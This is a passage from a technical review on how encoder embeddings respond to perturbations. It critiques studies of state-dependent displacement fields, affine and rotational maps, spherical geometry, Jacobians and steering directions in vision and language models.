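No photograph in these data has a true counterpart. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs are approximate, but argue that the statistical tests and classification results are enough to support their main claims. Approximate pairs affect the two halves of the finding differently.

Within a regime, least-distance matching can inflate agreement, as it did for the three photographs, and leaving out the scored pair does not prevent it. Suppose that the two classes have the same distribution, and that the total variance of an embedding is V. The sum of all n responses does not depend on the matching, and its expected squared length is 2nV. This squared length is also the sum of the squared lengths of the individual responses plus all the dot products between different responses. Matching makes the individual responses shorter, so the dot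 products have to be positive on average. If L is the average squared length after matching, the mean pairwise cosine is about

(2V/L − 1) / (n − 1)

With 30 pairs, a matching that reduces the squared length by a fifth would produce a leave-one-out score of about 0.04, and one that halves it would produce about 0.13. The baseline uses unmatched pairs, so it does not include this effect. Most scores within regimes are far too high for the effect to explain them. The lowest the study shows is 0.20, for clean and dirty carpets in the supervised transformer. But the 99.1% is probably a little too high, and shuffling the class labels before matching would give a better baseline.

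Comparisons across regimes mainly risk overstating how much the directions differ. If people tend to photograph dirty kitchens in worse light than clean ones, but photograph clean and dirty carpets equally well, the kitchen direction includes a change in lighting. The kitchen and carpet directions then differ more than they would if the photographs showed the same kitchen and the same carpet before and after getting dirty. Some of the fragmentation may therefore come from the photographs rather than the encoders. This is less of a concern for the rendered spheres and synthetic dots.

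A second objection is that the 52.2% counts every test that beats the baseline equally, however small the cosine. A cosine of 0.05 captures 0.25% of a response's squared length and a cosine of 0.29 captures about 8%, but each counts as one success. With a hundred pairs, even a tiny cosine can be statistically significant, while a test with 30 pairs can miss a direction that the regimes share. The percentage therefore measures how often a shared component is detectable, not how often one direction would be useful. For the supervised transformer, even the cross-regime successes are too small to matter in practice.

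### Environmental directions across the United States

Regimes are groups that someone chose in advance. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, looked for directions that change from place to place. AlphaEarth is a Google model that turns satellite data into 64 numbers for each location and year. They used 12.1 million of these vectors from the contiguous United States, covering roughly 1.7 million grid points, about 2.75 km apart, over seven years.

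For properties such as precipitation and elevation, they fitted a linear regression that predicts the property from the embedding and took its coefficients as the direction for that property. They did this once for all the data and again around each of 500 locations, using only the 100 nearest neighbours. They then compared the local directions with the global one:

| Property | Cosine between local and global directions |
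|---|---|
| Precipitation | 0.14 |
| Temperature | 0.21 |
| Vegetation index | 0.28 |
| Elevation | 0.36 |
| Random directions in 64 dimensions | 0.10 |

The direction that predicts rainfall around one location is nearly unrelated to the one that predicts it over the whole country. A related test compared the axis along which embeddings vary most locally with the one along which they vary most overall, and found an average cosine of 0.17. The paper compares this with a random baseline of 0.125, but its formula for that baseline gives 0.10, so the alignment is slightly further above chance than it appears.

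This is weaker evidence for state dependence than the vision study provides. Nobody perturbed the rainfall, so there are no response vectors, and regression coefficients, like classifier weights, need not point in the direction an embedding moves when the input changes. Estimating 64 coefficients from 100 neighbours also leaves a lot of sampling error, which would make local directions differ even if the true direction were the same everywhere. And the global regressions fitted well, with an R² of 0.84 for precipitation and 0.98 for elevation, so a single direction does predict elevation despite the local rotation.

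Rahman and colleagues also tested the directions by moving each of the 500 embeddings along one, looking up the nearest real embedding, and checking whether the property had changed as intended. A shift of one local standard deviation along the regression directions changed the property by only 0.007 standard deviations. Directions from a local principal component analysis changed it by 0.073 standard deviations, but also changed other properties. The changes may be small partly because the steps were too short to reach a different location.

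They offer two interpretations of the rotation. The embedding space may be curved, so that a direction that is right at one point is wrong at another. Alternatively, the rotation may reflect how processes on the Earth's surface vary from place to place. For instance, extra rain might turn a dry grassland green but do little to a forest. In that case, an encoder with one global rain direction would misrepresent the land.

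### The same blur, opposite effects

*Beyond Perturbation Magnitude* measures a volume that is smaller when a clip's text, video and audio embeddings agree more closely. The strongest blur lowered this volume for 403 of 878 clips and raised it for the rest. The strongest audio noise lowered it for 211.

These opposite changes can alter search rankings, which would stay the same if blur raised every score by the same amount. Blurring all the candidate videos reversed the order of the correct video and one of its ten closest competitors in 10.5% of comparisons. However, the share of searches that ranked the correct video first fell only from 42.9% to 40.0%.

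The paper's test does not support the conclusion that the effect of blur depends on where a clip started. The test predicted each clip's response by combining the slope of the volume at the clip's original embeddings with the average movement of other clips. For blur, it predicted the sign of the response correctly between 48% and 60% of the time, which is close to guessing.

For audio noise, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual responses in the same collection of 878 clips, and 0.42 in a second collection. This is reasonable evidence that the response depends on the starting point. The paper also reports that the predicted sign was right 76% of the time in the first collection, but always predicting an increase would have done as well, because 667 of the 878 responses (76%) were increases.

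Blur is deterministic, so encoder noise cannot explain why it affects clips differently. The differences depend either on something in the full embeddings that the three cosines leave out, or on details of the video that the encoder does not retain. In the first case, a better predictor could anticipate the response from the starting embedding, but in the second, the only way to find the response would be to run the blurred video through the encoder.

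### One vector for each starting point

The function m(z) is a vector field that assigns a displacement to every starting point, like a weather map with a wind arrow at each location. For a fixed shift, all the arrows are identical. With separate regimes, the arrows agree within each region and differ between regions. The mean response is the average of the arrows at the examples' starting points, so a different sample can give a different mean even if the encoder and the perturbation are unchanged.

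Recent work on steering generative models lets the steering direction depend on the starting point. *PolyGandr* (2026) treats steering directions as a vector field, in which the direction can vary from point to point, and treats a single global direction as a simplifying assumption. *Steering Fields* (2026) recomputes the direction at every step of generating an image. In language models, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) looked for the direction that most promotes a given concept in each of eight neutral contexts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across contexts, and a direction moved to another context kept only 10% to 40% of its alignment.

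World models learn such fields directly. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, so that a robot can compare plans before acting. Here the action plays the role of the perturbation. Zhu, Li and Zhu (2026), in *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models*, studied models that encode each observation as a vector z and predict the next one. They wrote the prediction as a displacement:

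F(z, a) = predicted next embedding − z

where a is the action. On new data from four simulated control tasks, the learned field predicted the actual displacements with an R² of 0.98 to 0.997. This R² compares the errors with the spread around the mean displacement, so predicting the same vector for every transition would score about zero. A global affine map, which adds a fixed linear function of the state and the action to a constant, explained only 13% to 63% of the variation in the learned field.

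These results show that a displacement field can be predictable even when neither one vector nor one affine rule describes it. They may overstate this predictability, though, because the encoder and predictor were trained together, and the encoder could have learned to produce embeddings that are easy to predict. The model also takes the last three steps as input, so the field depends on slightly more than the current state. The affine map's error includes nonlinear responses to the action as well as state dependence.

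Making displacements point in more similar directions does not always improve results. Zhu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes consecutive displacements to point the same way. At the strongest setting, the success rate rose from 90% to 99% on a task of moving between two rooms and from 77% to 87% on a task with a cube, but fell from 95% to 21% on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The penalty made predictions for different actions more alike, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that when they are too alike, good and bad plans become hard to tell apart.

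Qing, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ActField*, built the dependence on the state into the model's equations. Leaving out the time and a reference image, the embedding moves with the velocity

dz/dτ = f(z) + G(z) ψ(a)

Here τ is time, f(z) is how the embedding would move without the action, ψ(a) is an encoding of the action, and G(z) determines which way the action moves the embedding from its current state. The model adds up these small movements to predict the final embedding.

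At any one state, the push is proportional to the encoded action, so doubling ψ(a) doubles the push. The total displacement may not double, because a stronger action takes the embedding through different states, where G(z) may point in a different direction. A response that is linear at every starting point can therefore still be nonlinear in the size of the perturbation once the embedding has moved far enough.

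## Linear maps and rotations that move each example differently

Among displacement fields that vary from place to place, the simplest need only one matrix and one vector. Suppose that the perturbed embedding is an affine function of the original embedding z_i:

f(T(x_i)) = A z_i + b

Here A is a D × D matrix and b is a vector, and both are the same for every example. Subtracting z_i gives the response:

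d_i = (A − I) z_i + b

If A is the identity matrix I, every example moves by b, which is the fixed shift. For any other A, the response depends on where the example starts. Calling the response linear is therefore a weaker claim than saying it follows one direction, and low agreement between response vectors is not evidence against linearity.

The rank of A − I, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, connects the two claims. At rank 1 we can write A − I as v wᵀ, and if b also lies along v, then

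d_i = (w · z_i + β) v

A rank-1 linear map still moves every example along one fixed line, but the starting embedding now determines how far each one moves. With a rank-2 map, the responses can point in any direction within a plane.

### Ten degrees round a circle

If points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin are all rotated anticlockwise by 10 degrees, each point moves 2 sin 5° ≈ 0.17 units. The point on the right moves up, the top one moves left, the left one moves down and the bottom one moves right. The response vectors point in every direction, and their mean is exactly zero.

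Rotating each embedding by the same angle predicts its response exactly, but every statistic of agreement fails to detect this. The effect size is zero, a fixed shift captures none of the responses' squared length, and the best line through the origin captures half of it, as any other line through the origin would. No classifier can detect the rotation from single embeddings either, because the rotated points cover the same circle as the originals.

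The result depends on which points are in the sample. If the starting points cover only part of the circle, their responses agree better:

| Arc that the starting points cover | Mean cosine with the mean response | Share captured by a fixed shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 180° | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 270° | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 360° | undefined | 0.00 |

Under a rotation, a nearly perfect global direction would appear in tests on similar examples but not in tests on a wide range of them. This may also explain the vision encoders whose directions agreed within regimes but not across them. A single rotation would produce that pattern if each regime occupied its own short arc, and cosines between directions could not distinguish this from each regime having its own unrelated direction.

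### Embeddings of length 1

Many encoders rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. This limits how alike the responses can be. If z and z + v both have length 1, then expanding |z + v|² = 1 gives

z · v = −|v|²/2

so the cosine between z and v must be −|v|/2. Only examples on one slice of the sphere, perpendicular to v, can move by exactly v. For a short shift this is a mild condition. A shift of length 0.1 requires a cosine of −0.05, and in hundreds of dimensions unrelated directions often have cosines about that small. A shift of length 1 requires every example to start with a cosine of −0.5, and a varied collection will not satisfy that.

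Adding the same vector to every embedding and then rescaling to length 1 produces different responses for different embeddings. For example, if the added vector is (0, 0.5), the embedding (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45), so its response is (−0.11, 0.45). The embedding (0, 1) becomes (0, 1.5), which rescales to (0, 1), so its response is zero.

An affine map that keeps every point of the sphere on the sphere must be a rotation or a reflection, unless it sends all the points to the same place. This is a weak reason to look for rotations in normalised embeddings, because real embeddings occupy only part of the sphere and a map needs to keep just those points on it.

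The alternative is to do the arithmetic along the sphere. The tangent space at a point μ is the flat space that touches the sphere there, as a sheet of card touches a ball. Two formulas convert between them:

log_μ(u) = θ · (u − (μ·u)μ) / |u − (μ·u)μ|, with θ = arccos(μ·u)

exp_μ(t) = cos|t| · μ + sin|t| · t/|t|

The logarithm turns the arc from μ to u into a straight arrow with the same starting direction and the same length, θ in radians. The exponential turns an arrow back into a point on the sphere. We can add arrows in the tangent space like ordinary vectors, and the exponential of the sum always has length 1.

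### Does the curvature matter?

In *Not Only Text*, Berasi, Farina and colleagues (2025) applied this to CLIP's image embeddings. They took μ to be the point with the smallest average squared distance to the data, measured along the sphere, and mapped every image to a vector in the tangent space at μ. The direction for an attribute such as "suede" or an object such as "sandals" is the average of the vectors for images that show it. Their estimate for suede sandals is exp_μ(v_suede + v_sandals), even if the training data contain no suede sandals. For comparison, they repeated the procedure in flat space with ordinary subtraction and addition.

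They then gave each photograph the label of the closest estimate. The score is the area, in per cent, under the trade-off curve between accuracy on familiar combinations and accuracy on new ones. UT-Zappos contains shoes in 16 materials, and most of the regimes in the previous section came from MIT-States.

| Encoder and dataset | Tangent space | Flat space | Text prompts, no decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
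| CLIP, UT-Zappos | 13.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| CLIP, MIT-States | 8.6 | 2.0 | 11.1 |
| SigLIP, UT-Zappos | 24.7 | 1.6 | 24.6 |
| SigLIP, MIT-States | 11.9 | 3.6 | 22.2 |

Berasi and colleagues conclude that linear structures cannot decompose visual concepts and that a decomposition must account for the geometry. The flat method does score far below the tangent-space method, but curvature probably doesn't explain most of the gap. According to the supplement to *Not Only Text*, CLIP's image embeddings lie on average 0.49 radians from their mean on UT-Zappos and 0.78 on MIT-States. At those distances, the logarithm lengthens the part of an embedding at right angles to the mean by only 4% and 11%. The text embeddings for UT-Zappos are further from their mean (0.56 radians), yet the flat method scored 4.0 on them, compared with 6.4 in the tangent space.

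Differences in vector length are a more likely explanation for the gap. The average embedding of many varied photographs is shorter than 1, by an amount that differs between concepts. The flat version, as the paper defines it, adds these averages without rescaling the result, and the classifier then compares dot products, which depend on length. The exponential map always returns a vector of length 1. Rescaling the flat sums to length 1 would show how much of the gap remains.

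Curvature alone can make response vectors disagree, by an amount that depends on the direction of the shift. Suppose two objects lie on opposite sides of the mean, each 0.6 radians away, and both get the same tangent-space shift of 0.3 radians. The cosine between their measured responses is 0.998 if the shift is at right angles to the line between the objects, and 0.36 if it lies along that line. In hundreds of dimensions, most differences between examples are nearly at right angles to any given shift, so the right-angle case should be more typical. Agreement as low as 0.1 or 0.2 usually involves something besides curvature.

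These data are labelled photographs, not before-and-after pairs, so the experiments test how averages are arranged and give little evidence about individual responses. The same limit applies to *Compositionality with Primitives* (Vaish, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), which extended the method to DINOv2, treated as flat, and to hyperbolic encoders, whose embeddings lie on a surface that curves the opposite way to a sphere. Vaish and colleagues found attribute and object directions in all three geometries. Tangent-space directions were sufficient for flat and spherical embeddings, while hyperbolic ones benefited from averages computed on the surface itself. In the flat case the logarithm is subtraction, and Vaish and colleagues score with cosines, which ignore length. Their finding therefore fits the explanation that length, not curvature, made the flat version for CLIP fail.

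### Negation as a rotation

Berasi and colleagues use one tangent space for all the data. *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, by Michael Freenor and Lauren Alvarez, uses a different one for each sentence. Their method, called RISE, learns a change such as negation from pairs of sentences with embeddings n_i (neutral) and v_i (changed):

1. Compute the arrow log(v_i) in the tangent space at n_i.
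2. Turn the whole space so that n_i lands on a fixed reference point e₁. The arrow turns with it, so the arrows of all sentences end up in the same tangent space.
3. Average the arrows to get a prototype, p.

To predict the negation of a new sentence, RISE rotates p back into the tangent space at that sentence's embedding, then moves a distance |p| along the arc in that direction. On the circle, step 2 would make all the response arrows identical, so their agreement would rise from 0 to 1.

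Freenor and Alvarez tested negation, conditionality ("P" becomes "if P") and politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese, Tamil, Thai, Arabic and Zulu. GPT-4.5 wrote 1,000 sentence pairs for each change in each language. The encoders were text-embedding-3-large (3,072 dimensions), bge-m3 (1,024) and mBERT (768). The score is the mean cosine between RISE's predicted embeddings and the actual embeddings of held-out sentences. The average score over encoders and language pairs was 0.788 for negation, 0.780 for conditionality and 0.762 for politeness. Prototypes learned in one language kept 77% to 95% of their advantage in the others. Prototypes moved from text-embedding-3-large into bge-m3 scored 0.80 to 0.82 for English and 0.63 to 0.66 for Zulu.

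They compared RISE with two other methods. The mean difference vector averages the displacements without the turning step, and Procrustes alignment fits one rotation to all sentences. The comparison used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that test grammar, and SICK, which pairs sentences by how their meanings relate.

| Method | BLiMP | SICK | Across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
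| Mean difference vector | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Procrustes (one rotation) | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

(A different table in the paper puts RISE between 0.62 and 0.74 on SICK.)

These are endpoint scores, with all the problems described earlier. A cosine of 0.788 leaves 38 degrees between the predicted and true embeddings, which is an improvement only if the unchanged sentence was further away. The paper's tables compare RISE with other methods and random baselines but not with the unchanged sentence. This omission matters most for BLiMP, where the two sentences of a pair are nearly identical. The paper also reports an "advantage ratio", which is higher for politeness than for negation in all three encoders, the reverse of their order by cosine.

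The comparison does not support the claim that rotating is better than adding. RISE and the mean difference vector perform about the same. The mean difference baseline also uses the sphere's logarithm and exponential, so no method in the comparison uses plain subtraction. Only the method that fits a single rotation does badly.

Algebra suggests why RISE and the mean difference come out level. With the reflection that the paper recommends for step 2, the direction RISE assigns to a sentence n is

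p − (n·p) / (1 − n₁) · (n − e₁)

where n₁ is the first coordinate of n. The second term is the only part that differs between sentences, and it is proportional to n·p. If the cosine between a sentence's embedding and p is 0.1 and n₁ is near zero, the assigned direction is within about 8 degrees of p itself. So unless embeddings have sizeable cosines with the prototype, RISE is close to a fixed shift followed by a return to the sphere. The formula is also not linear in n, so RISE does not describe one linear map, despite the word "rotation". Each sentence travels the same angle in its own plane.

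Freenor and Alvarez offer two further pieces of evidence for a shared structure, and both are weaker than they look. They prove that applying two small changes in either order gives nearly the same result, but this is true of short moves on any smooth surface, whatever the encoder has learned. They also report cosines above 0.95 between the average negated embeddings of different languages after step 2. Those averages include the part of each embedding that lies along e₁, which all languages share by construction. If a sentence and its negation have a cosine of 0.8, and the rest of each average has length 0.3, the averages for two languages with unrelated negation arrows would still have a cosine of 0.88.

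### Fitted maps for flipped and rotated images

Computer vision researchers were fitting linear maps to perturbed inputs a decade earlier. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) called an encoder equivariant to a change if one simple map takes the features of every original image to those of its changed version. HOG, a hand-designed method that records edge directions in each part of an image, is exactly equivariant to left-right flips, which only reorder its features. If a flip swaps two features, (a, b) becomes (b, a), so the response is (b − a, a − b). Images can therefore move in opposite directions along the same line, and the mean response can be zero even though the map is exact.

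Lenc and Vedaldi then tested AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They altered the images, inserted a linear map after one of the layers to compensate, and measured how often the network's top answer was wrong. On unaltered images, the top answer was wrong 43% of the time.

| Change to the image | No correction | Map after layer 1 | Map after layer 5 |
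|---|---|---|---|
| Left–right flip | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Upside-down flip | 75% | 43% | 51% |
| Shrinking to 0.71 of its size | 61% | 45% | 50% |
| 90° rotation | 75% | 44% | 53% |

A linear map after the first layer repairs nearly all the damage. Later layers are harder to repair, which Lenc and Vedaldi attribute to their more specialised features. The left–right flip needs no repair because the network is already invariant to it.

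The errors in the table come from maps trained to restore the correct classification rather than to reproduce the original features. From the third layer onwards, these maps classified better than maps fitted to the features, but reproduced the features less accurately. A map can therefore undo a perturbation's effect on classification without accurately describing how the embeddings moved.

*Learning image representations tied to ego-motion* (2015) trained image features to respond predictably to camera movement and scored how well a map predicted the resulting change in the embedding. The score divides the distance between the map's prediction and the true embedding by the distance between the original and changed embeddings. A score of 0 is a perfect prediction, and 1 means the map did no better than assuming no change. The paper also tested combinations of movements, such as up and right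 together, that were absent from the training pairs. RISE's cosines would be much easier to interpret on this scale.

Hernandez and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023. For relations such as the one between a country and its capital, they used a single affine map to approximate how the model computes the answer from its internal vector for the subject. This worked for some factual, commonsense and linguistic relations. For many others, the model answered correctly but no such map reproduced its answers. The map runs from one layer of the model to another, so subtracting its input from its output gives no meaningful response vector, and a successful map is not evidence of a shared direction.

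### Too many parameters

In 768 dimensions, a fixed shift has 768 parameters and a full affine map has 590,592. With up to 769 training examples, the affine map can almost always fit the responses perfectly, even if they are pure noise, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the responses follow an affine pattern.

A fitted linear map improves slowly with more data. Suppose that every example moves by the same vector plus noise, and that the embeddings are normally distributed. An ordinary least-squares map fitted to 1,536 examples then has about twice the squared error of the true shift on new examples. The map needs about 8,500 examples to get within 10% of the true shift's error, whereas the mean response needs only 10.

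Lenc and Vedaldi found that least squares overfitted badly even on small HOG arrays, with about a million matrix entries to fit and 1,000 training images. Penalising large entries (ridge regression) did better. The best method allowed each output feature to depend on only five inputs, so 0.2% of the matrix was non-zero. It recovered the 180-degree rotation exactly, which neither of the others did. For AlexNet they used the same small filters at every position in the image, which greatly reduces the number of parameters.

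Overfitting may also explain why Procrustes failed in the RISE experiments, although Freenor and Alvarez attribute the failure to a single rotation being too rigid. A rotation in 3,072 dimensions has 4.7 million free parameters, and the 1,000 pairs for each language and change span at most 1,000 of those dimensions. The fitted rotation is largely arbitrary in the remaining dimensions, where sentences in a new language are likely to have much of their embedding. Procrustes scored best on BLiMP and by far the worst across languages, as we would expect from a flexible model applied outside the region of its training data.

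The three standard remedies work best together. One is a low-rank map, in which A − I is the product of a tall matrix and a wide one. At rank 5 in 768 dimensions, this takes about 7,700 parameters. It suits perturbations that affect only a few features of the input, but would not suit a left–right flip, which reorders nearly everything.

Regularisation penalises complicated maps. The usual ridge penalty on A pulls every predicted embedding towards a single point, whereas a penalty on A − I pulls the map towards the same shift for every example. The shift then varies between examples only where this improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

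The third remedy is to score the map on examples not used to fit it, and the choice of examples matters as much as their number. An affine map in 768 dimensions can give each of up to 769 regimes its own arbitrary direction, provided that the centres of the regimes are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). The map could then score well on new kitchens and new carpets even if it had only fitted a separate direction for each group. Leaving out every carpet, fitting the map on the other regimes and predicting how dirt moves carpet embeddings would show whether it had done more than that.

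## Nonlinearity in the size of the perturbation

An affine map fitted to photographs blurred at one strength describes the effect of blur only at that strength. At half the strength, a photograph's embedding might move half as far in the same direction, hardly move at all, or move in a different direction. How one photograph's embedding moves as blur increases is a separate question from whether different photographs' embeddings move alike, though the two are easy to confuse.

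### The Jacobian and the second-order term

Treat an input x as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the perturbation as a list δ of changes to those numbers. If the encoder f is smooth, meaning that its output has no jumps or corners, then

f(x + δ) − f(x) = J(x)δ + ½ H(x)[δ, δ] + higher-order terms

J(x), the Jacobian of the encoder at x, is a matrix with one row for each embedding coordinate and one column for each input number. Each entry is the rate at which that coordinate changes when only that input number changes. Multiplying J(x) by δ adds up the effects of all the pixel changes, as if each rate stayed constant.

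The rates are not constant in general, and H(x) describes how they change. If the input first moves by u, the response to a further change v changes by the vector H(x)[u, v], to first order.

If we scale the perturbation by a factor t, the first-order term grows in proportion to t and the second-order term in proportion to t². The two terms usually point in different directions, so the direction of the response changes as t grows. Suppose the first-order term is (1, 0) and the second-order term is (0, 0.1) at t = 1. The response is then (1, 0.1), about 6 degrees from the first-order prediction. At t = 10 it is (10, 10), 45 degrees from the prediction.

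### Proportional for one example, the same for all examples

Whether one example's response grows in proportion to the perturbation is separate from whether J(x) is the same for all examples, as three small encoders show. Each takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The perturbation raises x₁ from 0 to t, as blur might, and x₂ stands for everything else that differs between examples.

| Encoder output | Response | Proportional to t? | Same for all examples? |
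|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0, x₂) | (t, 0, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| (x₁ cos x₂, x₁ sin x₂, x₂) | (t cos x₂, t sin x₂, 0) | Yes | No |
| (x₁, x₁², x₂) | (t, t², 0) | No | Yes |

With the second encoder, each example's embedding moves in a straight line at a constant rate as t increases, but the direction differs between examples. If x₂ is uniform over the full circle, the mean response is zero at every strength. With the third encoder, a single shift vector describes every example's response exactly at any given strength, but that vector changes from (1, 1, 0) at t = 1 to (3, 9, 0) at t = 3. Weakening the perturbation brings the third encoder's responses close to a single line, but the second encoder's responses still point in different directions.

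Neither of these two encoders is linear. A smooth encoder has the form Jx + b exactly when its Jacobian is the same at every input, so one whose Jacobian varies is nonlinear. The same second derivatives cause both failures. The response of one example bends because of H[δ, δ], while the responses of examples x and x′ differ because of H[x′ − x, δ], averaged along the line between them. In the second encoder, the first term is zero but the second is not. It therefore makes little sense to treat state dependence and nonlinearity as rival explanations of why J(x)δ differs between examples. It is more useful to ask how far the input has to move before the bending matters.

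If the encoder's curvature is about the same in all directions, which is a crude assumption, the difference between two examples' responses is about 2|x′ − x|/|δ| times as large as the second-order term of either. Two photographs usually differ from each other far more than a photograph differs from its slightly blurred copy. If they differ 10 times as much, the difference between their responses is about 20 times as large as the second-order term. We should therefore expect responses to differ between examples well before any single response stops being proportional to the size of the perturbation.

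Responses can also differ between inputs even when the encoder is linear, because the perturbation may change each input differently. For example, blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This is a linear operation B, so blurring changes a photograph x by δ = (B − I)x. A linear encoder's response is J(B − I)x, which differs between photographs and is a linear function of x, as in the previous section.

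Doubling the radius of a blur does not double the change in the pixels, so a response that is not proportional to the radius is weak evidence that the encoder is nonlinear. Fading between the original image x and the blurred image T(x), by computing x + t(T(x) − x), makes the pixel change proportional to t.

### Edits to text have no small version

A text encoder looks up a fixed vector for each token, so real sentences reach only isolated points in the space of possible inputs. Golden (2025) makes this observation in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* and sees no obvious need to study the points in between. But the Jacobian describes how the embedding responds to infinitesimal moves into the space between those points. For text, these are changes that no writer can make, just as no writer can insert a tenth of the word "not".

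The number of edits can stand in for size, for example one typo, then two, then four. Each typo changes a different part of the text, so this tests whether effects add up. If δ₁ and δ₂ are two edits that replace tokens, the response to both minus the two separate responses is about H[δ₁, δ₂], which is zero for a linear encoder. Additivity can fail badly with negation. "The shop is not not open" means roughly the same as "The shop is open", so an encoder that represents the meaning ought to move back towards the original embedding after the second "not". More edits may also make the text longer, which by itself moves the embedding.

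The other substitute is interpolation, which replaces the vector for "hot" with points along the line between it and the vector for "cold". This gives a continuous scale, but the encoder was not trained on the intermediate inputs, and its behaviour on them may have little to do with its behaviour on text. The method suits replacements better than insertions, because inserting a word shifts every later token to a new position. Many experiments instead interpolate the activations inside a language model.

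### Jacobians of image models

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) perturbed the inputs to models that predict brain activity from photographs. Each model passes an image through a frozen network, then applies a linear readout to predict activity in regions that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. The readout was fitted to brain scans of four people. Since the readout is linear, the Jacobian of the whole model is the network's Jacobian times a fixed matrix.

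For each image, McNeal and Ratan Murty searched for the change of a given size that altered the prediction most. Changes too faint for people to notice pushed predictions far outside their normal range, while shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect. The first-order term is enough to explain this difference. A random change has a cosine of about 1/√p with the gradient, where p is the number of input values, so it moves the prediction about √p times less than a change along the gradient. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √p is about 390.

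They then computed the Jacobian of the 50 best-predicted voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) and compared the pixel pattern that each model was most sensitive to. The cosine between the patterns of standard networks was near zero, even though these networks predicted the brain data about equally well. Networks trained to resist such perturbations had more similar patterns.

This comparison varies the model while holding the image fixed, so it can't show whether one direction can summarise a single model's responses to different images. The curves of sensitivity against perturbation size also don't test proportionality, because sensitivity is the largest change that any perturbation of a given size can cause, and the perturbation that causes it can differ from one size to the next.

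### An exact linear map for every input

Golden showed that many language models can be rewritten exactly as linear maps, with a map that can differ for each input. The method writes each nonlinear operation as its input multiplied by a factor that depends on that input. For example, the Swish function, which some models apply to their activations, is x · sigmoid(βx). Golden computes sigmoid(βx) for the actual input and then treats it as a constant, so the function becomes a multiplication by that constant. The same method works for the attention weights and for the division that normalises each layer's activations. With all these factors held constant, the model's output is found by multiplying each token's vector by its own matrix and adding the results. In models of up to 14 billion parameters, this sum matched the real output to within a relative error of 10⁻¹³.

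The ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce the output in this way. For example, f(x) = x² equals 9 at x = 3. Freezing one factor gives the map "multiply by 3", which returns 9, while multiplying by the derivative, 6, gives 18. But the derivative better predicts how the output changes. If x rises to 3.1, the output rises by 0.61, compared with a prediction of 0.60 from the derivative and 0.30 from the frozen map. Golden's matrices therefore reproduce the output at one input, but response vectors depend on the ordinary Jacobian, J.

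As with the fitted affine maps, an exact match alone proves little, because the matrix yxᵀ/|x|² maps any nonzero input x exactly to any output y. Golden's matrices are informative because they come from the model's own weights and a few directions account for most of their effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of those directions correspond to words such as "bridge" and "highway".

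The matrices have to be recomputed for every input, and Golden expects them to differ greatly even between nearby inputs. In three pilot examples, applying a matrix computed from "The Golden Gate" to an unrelated prompt made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, so the matrices seem to contain content from the inputs they were computed from. A model can therefore have an exact linear description at each input without any linear rule that several inputs share.

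### How far the first-order term reaches in language models

The remaining experiments change a language model's internal activations rather than its input. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026), in *Transformer Field Theory*, tested first-order predictions in GPT-2 small on 20 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". For each pair, they took the difference between the activations at the final token and added it, at various strengths, to the first prompt's activation. They measured how much the score for "Paris" rose relative to that for "Madrid", and compared this with the first-order prediction, the gradient times the added vector.

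The predictions were good for most pairs. The absolute error grew with the strength, but the median relative error stayed small over the range they tested. This is evidence of proportionality, but in an easy case, because they added the vector at layer 10 of a 12-layer model, which leaves few layers for nonlinearity to develop. The gradient that Hu and colleagues computed halfway through a much larger model predicted failures poorly. The 12-layer experiment also used a separate vector and gradient for each pair, so it doesn't show whether one vector would work for all 20 countries.

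In a separate test at layer 7, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez added two vectors to one activation, separately and together. Departures from proportionality and additivity were mostly below 20%. At some other layers and tokens, the response was strongly nonlinear.

*A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, gives a much more pessimistic result. Its author studied eight small language models with 120 inputs each, and seven methods of finding directions. Along each direction, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) changes by approximately

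gα + ½hα² + (1/6)kα³

where α is the multiplier on the direction, and g, h and k are the first three derivatives of the loss. The author defined a safe radius as the α at which the sizes of the last two terms add up to half the size of the first. The predicted radius had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.80 with the measured one, depending on the model.

At α = 1, a common default strength, the response was no longer linear on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method (range 52% to 100%). At the same strength, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of changing an activation from the gradient alone, captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect.

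I would not carry the 92% over to embeddings, because the loss is nonlinear even when the activations respond perfectly linearly. Suppose the correct token has one rival, and a push raises the correct token's score relative to the rival's from 0 to 4. The initial slope predicts that the loss falls by 2.0, but it falls by only 0.67 because it cannot go below zero. The criterion is also relative, so an input can fail with very little curvature if the direction has almost no first-order effect on it. Measuring the loss and using a relative criterion may account for much of the contrast with the GPT-2 result.

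### Plateaus

In some experiments the response stays nearly flat up to a threshold and then jumps. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the last token's activation after the first layer for two prompts, giving vectors A and B. They ran the model on the first prompt with that activation replaced by A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final layer's activation moved.

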